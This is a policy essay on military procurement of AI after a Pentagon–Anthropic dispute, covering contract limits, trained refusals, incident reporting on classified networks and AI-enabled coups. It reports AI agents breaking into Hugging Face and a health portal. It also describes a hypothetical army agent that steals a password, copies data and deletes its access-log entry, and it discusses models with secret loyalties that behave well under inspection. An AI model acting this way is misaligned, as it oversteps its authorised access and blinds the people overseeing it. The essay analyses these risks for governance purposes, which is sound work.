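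It is less clear how the clause applies to refusals that a company trains into a model. A usage policy is only a promise by the customer, but a refusal trained into the model, such as one to plan a certain kind of attack, prevents a use even if the company told the government about it before delivery. The memorandum does not say whether government approval would make such a refusal acceptable. The White House fact sheet suggests that it might, because it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

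The ban on remote shutdown has a good military reason, since people could die if a model stopped during an air defence battle. But the ban also removes a safeguard against a misaligned model. If a developer discovered after delivery that its model concealed some of its actions from operators, the developer could not withdraw or repair the model on its own authority. It would have to persuade officials, and NSPM-11's public text does not oblige them to act on the warning.

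Under the termination clause, agencies are to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may terminate for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier, or for default, which treats the supplier as at fault and can leave it paying the extra cost of a replacement. The text does not define a pattern or provide a hearing. An agency could also use the clause against a company that helped it carry out unlawful surveillance, which the policies also forbid, but it would have to allege that its own surveillance was unlawful.

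An agency head may waive termination for up to a year if national security requires the relationship, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence on threats. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense reads this provision as covering the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. If that is right, the government treats Anthropic as a risk in one agency and a necessity in another. A one-year waiver partly reconciles these positions, but it also shows that a company with an unmatched model has more bargaining power than the memorandum suggests.

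### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI published its own limits on 8 July 2026. Its Pentagon contracts prohibit the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On paper, the limits in OpenAI's contract cover everything Anthropic asked for and more, yet the Pentagon kept OpenAI as a supplier and blacklisted Anthropic. The contract's detailed wording could explain the difference in treatment. If it defines mass surveillance as surveillance that existing law forbids, the limit is compatible with a clause allowing any lawful use, but it does not stop the Pentagon from buying and analyzing location records. If the definition also covers surveillance that is legal,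 the Pentagon has given OpenAI much of what it refused Anthropic, and the dispute was less about principle than officials claim. OpenAI's published summary does not show which definition the contract uses. In an internal memorandum obtained by the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's earlier deal "safety theater", but he was describing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the government's business.

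The verb "direct" is also ambiguous. A model clearly directs a weapon if it steers a drone to a target it selected, but arguably does not if it writes the drone's targeting software or ranks buildings for an officer to approve.

xAI agreed in early 2026 to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, while Google's Gemini was at first available only on unclassified ones. Hegseth's January order applies to their contracts as well. At the February meeting he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Their staff may see it differently, since employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

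### Who can check a limit on a classified network

Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was keeping its promises. The company does not see the prompts officers type into Claude Gov. A safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about the American strike on a girls' school in Iran. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have broken the company's limits. The limit on autonomous warfare does not cover decision support.

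A supplier can ask how the military uses its product, but doing so has become risky. Before the designation, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software company about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the questioning in the memorandum that justified the designation. Some other suppliers will therefore decide not to ask how their products are used.

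Companies that build military platforms on top of a model, such as the data firm Palantir, may see more of what users do. But secrecy rules bind them too, and they depend on the same customer. Officials with security clearances who work outside the chain of command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, are best placed to check whether the department keeps to the limits. To give the model's developer some assurance without revealing secrets, a contract could let an inspector review the stored risk scores and a sample of prompts, then tell the developer only whether the department had complied.

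Refusals that a developer trains into a model work without an inspector because they remain part of the model on a classified network, but they are imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. A request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Comparing two lists of phone numbers could help to find a kidnapped child or to identify everyone who attended two protests, and an official could split a large surveillance project into hundreds of such harmless-looking tasks. Trained refusals are the one kind of limit that does not depend on the customer's honesty, but the D.C. Circuit treated them as manipulation, so under its ruling they are also the limits most likely to get a supplier excluded.

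### How quickly a buyer can switch

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that military users resisted the order to stop using it, and that one contractor found Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

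The 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the matter said that it had used Claude until the previous week, including in operations against Iran (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* carries the BBC's report). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was more guarded when CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "not for sort of war activities" and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses, such as defending networks.

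A company's refusal can delay a determined buyer but rarely stops one permanently. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, from which today's system grew, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. A delay still gives Congress and the press time to learn of a planned use, and it forces officials to justify that use to another supplier. Delay is most useful when only one company has a suitable model, so it becomes less useful as agencies follow NSPM-11's instruction to buy from several.

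Suppliers can also abandon contract limits. Anthropic gave up most of its limits during the negotiations because a large customer asked. A company under financial pressure, or one with new owners, could give up the rest without telling the public. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it has had to answer to public investors since its shares began trading in November.

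Usage limits address only some of these catastrophes. They can make it harder to use a particular model in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. OpenAI's limit on high-stakes automated decisions might prevent its model from launching nuclear weapons by itself, though probably not from advising a president to do so. None of these limits would help against a misaligned model inside a classified system, because they restrict only what the customer does with the model. A leader trying to seize power with AI could choose the most compliant supplier, or threaten a reluctant one with the Defense Production Act.

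### Why both camps turn to Congress

People who distrust the companies and people who sympathise with them often conclude that Congress should decide by law how the military may use AI. The first group argues that a public body should make this decision instead of a private company, while the second argues that Anthropic's limits, if they are good ones, should still apply when the Pentagon changes supplier. Rozenshtein argues that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set the rules, but he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. These positions are consistent, because someone can think a company's terms are a poor substitute for law and also think that the government may not punish the company for insisting on them.

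The companies say much the same. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says its role is to help "inform those decisions, not make them alone". Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier company. Their position isn't wrong just because both have a commercial interest in it, but a statutory ban would also bind their competitors, and a company could no longer lose a contract by refusing to supply what the law prohibits. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that, after NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

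Not everyone agrees that Congress needs a role. AFPI wants officials accountable to the president and the public to keep making decisions about war, and the executive deciding alone would meet that standard. Existing law largely leaves these decisions to the executive, so the phrase "any lawful use" gives the Pentagon very wide freedom.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would narrow that freedom for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, whichever company the Pentagon chose. Supplier contracts would still be useful, because a legislature cannot list every fault of every new model. The Pentagon would still need its suppliers to state in writing which tasks a model is not yet fit to do, and they would need to be able to do so without fear of losing their other customers.

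## Advanced AI built or run by governments

Existing rules are least suited to two situations. In the first, the model itself misbehaves on a classified network, and the supplier's contract limits do not help. In the second, a government trains its own model, so there is no supplier to object.

### If an agent broke out on a military network

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month. In June, another OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

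The Australian incident did little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but apparently no patient records. Disclosure was slow, however, even without military secrecy. The intrusion took place on 18 June, and the government failed to detect it. OpenAI notified the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, and the public learned of the intrusion on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

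Suppose the US Army uses a commercial model on a classified network as an agent that plans deliveries of spare parts. The agent needs figures from another command's database but has no access to it. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, copies the figures and deletes its entry from the access log. Nobody is hurt, and a technician notices the gap in the log a month later.

| Who must be told? | OpenAI's incidents | The army's agent |
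|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI was the developer | No general duty |
| A state office | No report due in California | Probably none due |
| The EU's AI Office | Only if the incident counts as "serious" | The same, but the developer may not know of it |
| Congress | No duty under the state AI laws | Yes, if the department considers the incident "major" |
| The public | No duty under the state AI laws | No duty |

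No American statute appears to require the army to tell an AI developer about an incident involving its system. Pentagon contract rules do require suppliers to report attacks on their own networks to the department within 72 hours. The army might tell the developer anyway, because the developer is best placed to find the cause, but it could do so only through company staff with security clearances.

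The state laws on frontier AI would be little help even if the developer found out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack. They object that companies often cannot tell whether a harmless incident involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. A California emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The argument that these laws would require a report on the army's agent is weaker still, because the agent deceived its user and not its developer.

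California also accepts reports from members of the public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The army technician could not safely use this route, because disclosing classified information to a state official is normally a crime. If a report did reach the state, the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, would let officials pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to national security. The statute also exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law.

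The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents from companies that sell the most capable models in Europe. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying figures about spare parts does not meet this definition. The voluntary Code of Practice also asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to their models within five days. That provision comes closer to covering the copying, but American secrecy law could still prevent a report.

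The AI Office would have difficulty getting information about a military AI incident even from an EU member state such as France, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign governments under confidentiality agreements. This could help the US government learn about a civilian incident in Europe, but it does not entitle the EU to information about US military incidents.

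Congress has the best claim to be told when a government AI agent misbehaves. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to notify congressional committees within seven days of having reasonable grounds to believe that a major incident has occurred. An agent that uses a stolen password violates security policy, so its conduct would count as an incident, but whether the incident was major would depend on guidance that the executive branch writes and applies to itself. If the agent copied a few spreadsheets and deleted a log entry, officials could reasonably decide that the incident was minor, even though the deletion might be the best available evidence that the model is misaligned.

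The governance policy that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 could also require reporting within the executive branch, but the memorandum does not specify who must receive the reports or what they must cover. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill could also record the episode, if Congress enacts it.

The danger would be greater if the agent left the military network and entered a foreign one. Australia learned from OpenAI that it was dealing with a company's mistake, but a government that traced an intrusion to the American army would probably assume that the army had ordered it. A statute requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but it concerns operations the military intends. It would not oblige anyone to warn the foreign government that the agent was out of control.

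Civilian reporting law did not work much better in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and that none of the incidents triggered California's law. The Hugging Face case became public because the victim was an outside company, which detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

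On a classified network, the victim harmed by an AI system would often be another office of the same government, which has its own reasons to keep quiet. Outside researchers would need security clearances and an invitation. A legal duty to report therefore matters more on classified networks than in civilian settings, where victims and journalists can partly make up for a weak law.

### Ministries and laboratories as developers

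A ministry can be a provider under the EU AI Act, which defines the term to include a "public authority, agency or other body". It would take on the Act's duties for general-purpose models if it released its model to the public, but could dispute whether they applied if it kept the model for its own officers.

Public institutions already train general-purpose models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with details of its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion word fragments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per fragment:

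6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Apertus was trained with about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. A model like it would therefore fall outside those laws no matter who trained it. A government's legal status as a developer would matter only for a far larger project.

The New York and Illinois AI laws exclude government bodies. California's SB 53 does not expressly exclude them, but the state's courts usually presume that a general word such as "person" does not cover public agencies if covering them would interfere with their sovereign powers. A federal department would be immune from state regulation.

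National laboratories are a harder case, because private companies and universities run nearly all of the US Energy Department's 17 laboratories under contract. In California, for example, a private company called Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC operates Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons on a federally owned site. If that company trained a large enough general-purpose model, it would fit the term "frontier developer".

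A federally owned AI facility run by a contractor would probably escape most of the duties in state AI laws. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that states may not directly regulate a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly permits them to. Ohio could apply its workers' compensation rule to the plant because Congress had permitted it. Congress has given no such permission for state AI laws.

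### The Genesis Mission and plans for a state project

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the American programme closest to government-built advanced AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) orders the department to build a platform that uses federal scientific data to train "scientific foundation models" and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The platform must include supercomputers capable of large-scale model training, according to NEI Magazine's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* adds that it will also use proprietary data.

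The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and lists stronger national security among its goals. NSPM-11 extends that goal by instructing the energy secretary to develop ways to apply AI to national-security work. It also calls for a plan for high-security computing centres and for agencies to share any AI they build themselves with other national-security agencies where possible.

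Many Genesis models will probably be specialised, and would fall outside laws on general-purpose models for that reason alone. A model that predicts how metals age inside a warhead, for example, cannot run a ministry or command troops. But agents that plan and carry out research need broader abilities, and the same computers could train a general-purpose model if a president asked for one. Neither the Genesis order nor NSPM-11 calls for a government model to rival the best commercial ones.

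In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all mental work. A state-led project could pool scarce computing power, guard models against foreign spies and avoid a race that gives companies a reason to cut safety testing. It would also put the most capable model under a single chain of command and outside most civilian rules on AI developers.

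### AI that replaces people who could refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to depose President Mikhail Gorbachev. They controlled the army, the police and the KGB, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. Leaders who seize power, or cling to it after losing an election, depend on thousands of people to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can stop them.

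Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the check on a small group's power that comes from needing the consent of soldiers, police officers and officials. Once AI systems can do these people's work, the group needs only systems that obey it. The paper covers heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies, and identifies three ways AI could help such a group.

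- Singular loyalty: the government openly builds AI that obeys one leader or office. A president might order military drones that follow his commands without question and present this as a way to prevent mutiny.
- Secret loyalty: someone with access to the training process makes a model serve a hidden master while it appears to serve the state. If that model later helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
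- Exclusive access: a small group has a much more capable model than anyone else and uses it to plan a coup, break into its opponents' networks or design weapons.

A military exemption is relevant to all three because it prevents outside regulators from overseeing the models that a leader would need. NSPM-11 requires steerable AI without specifying whose objectives the AI should pursue, so a model that reliably helped a president disregard an election result would still be steerable. The memorandum defines the chain of command as serving a lawful objective and directs agencies to prioritise research into AI that meets mission requirements "including constitutional protections", but neither provision requires a model to refuse an unlawful order.

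A reader on LessWrong, an online forum, argued in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* that people who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and governments:

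- Rules for each model, including those sold to governments, should forbid it to help with a coup, and independent teams should test whether it follows them.
- Auditors should examine models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties.
- Security measures should prevent even senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards.
- Developers should share information about their models' capabilities, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable ones.
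- Government AI should not serve partisan interests, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

Replacing officials with AI could weaken the checks that constitutions place on governments. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, courts can declare orders unlawful, and states run elections. Sceptics can point out that these checks have survived many ambitious presidents. But courts have no troops and rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI did those officials' work, a ruling would still bind the same people, but fewer of them would be in a position to act on it.

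It would also be difficult to keep such a plan secret in a large, open company. Training a large model involves hundreds of people and leaves extensive records, and any engineer who noticed a secret loyalty could alert a journalist or a member of Congress. Secrecy would be easier in a classified project, where few people see the whole system and anyone who talks may go to prison. Singular loyalty does not require secrecy, because a leader can demand obedient weapons in public and justify them as military discipline.

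The best objection is that a government that takes power in a coup still needs human cooperation. In 1920, nationalist troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but civil servants refused to work for the new regime, a general strike cut off water and electricity, and the coup failed within days. AI and robots cannot yet do all the work of maintaining drones, powering data centres and growing food, so a leader who relied on them alone today would probably fail.

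This objection weakens as machines take over more jobs, and a leader need not replace everyone at once. A government with a few thousand loyal officers might need AI only to replace people who refuse orders. The scenario is less likely in the next few years than an ordinary software failure, but legislators would find it easier to set limits before military AI could enforce a leader's orders than afterwards.

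### Inspectors with security clearances

A legislature can have outsiders inspect a secret programme without publishing their findings. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to check safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its staff hold security clearances. The board cannot close a plant, but it makes recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. A similar board for AI could examine models that the government trains or installs on classified networks, starting with those at the Energy Department's laboratories.

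Few people have both a security clearance and the skill to examine an advanced model, and AI companies pay them far more than a government board could. Inspectors could also leak secrets or become too friendly with the agencies they inspect. The most serious difficulty is that a model with hidden aims may behave well during an inspection. Inspectors would therefore need access to the model, its training data and code, and records of who changed it. The records of changes would be especially useful for finding a secret loyalty, because somebody must have put it there.

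A president could still dismiss the inspectors or withdraw their clearances. An office that answers to the legislature, like the US Government Accountability Office, would be safer from dismissal but would depend on the executive for access to classified programmes. If an agency refused access, the inspectors could still tell legislators, who would then have a reason to withhold money.

### Classified reports to legislators

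Congress could require agencies to report AI incidents to its defence and intelligence committees, including those that cause no harm. The law could require a report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, alters a log, copies its own software or resists an operator's attempt to stop it. The army's logistics agent would meet the first two conditions. Officials would not have to decide whether the incident was major or whether the model had meant to deceive anyone.

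Arnold and Llerena's proposals for civilian law suggest a partial way to avoid overwhelming committees with trivial reports. Companies would give quick notice of the most serious incidents and a full account once the danger had passed. They could report the rest periodically, in aggregated and anonymous form. Arnold and Llerena also want a regulator to be able to revise the list of reportable incidents as experience shows which ones matter. For military networks, Congress could revise the list itself in its yearly defence bill.

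Agencies would worry that every incident report creates another copy of a secret. A report could leave out the operation and the data involved and still describe which model misbehaved, what access it had and how staff detected it. Officers might also hide incidents to protect their careers. Rules against reprisals for reporting would help, as would automatic records that the AI agent cannot alter, which inspectors could compare with the reports.

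Legislators may not understand what they receive. After a secret briefing in 2003 on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. A report on a misaligned model would be at least as hard for a legislator to judge alone. The committees would need their own technical staff, with clearance to read the reports and permission to question the people who wrote them.

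### Limits on whom military AI may obey

Restricting the orders that military AI accepts would be the most direct safeguard against a seizure of power. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, much as soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Congress could require this of government models by statute. The rule would then come from elected legislators, unlike the refusals that Anthropic trained into Claude.

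Commanders would object that a model can misjudge the law. It might refuse to fire on a hospital that the enemy was using as a missile base, even though the attack could be lawful after a warning. Soldiers could die while an officer tried to get the refusal reversed. An enemy could also feed the model false information to make lawful orders look illegal. These objections are strong on a battlefield but much weaker for armed or mass-surveillance systems used inside the country, where a government usually has time to ask for permission. A law could therefore apply a strict rule at home and leave foreign combat to the law of war.

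If an order needed two people's approval, one of them would have to be outside the executive, such as a judge, because everyone in the American executive ultimately reports to the president. The special court that approves intelligence wiretaps already works in secret and can act quickly. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorise a wiretap as long as the court receives an application within seven days. A president would probably argue that a judge's veto over military systems violates the commander in chief's powers. Congress would have a stronger legal case if it limited the rule to domestic law enforcement, where statutes already restrict the use of troops.

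A leader could remove software limits by ordering engineers to retrain the model, so the law would have to require outside approval for changes to the list of people it obeys, and an inspector would have to verify compliance. Even then, a model could not settle a disputed election in which two people each claimed to be commander in chief. It could follow the courts, but a rule requiring this would have to be in place before the dispute began.
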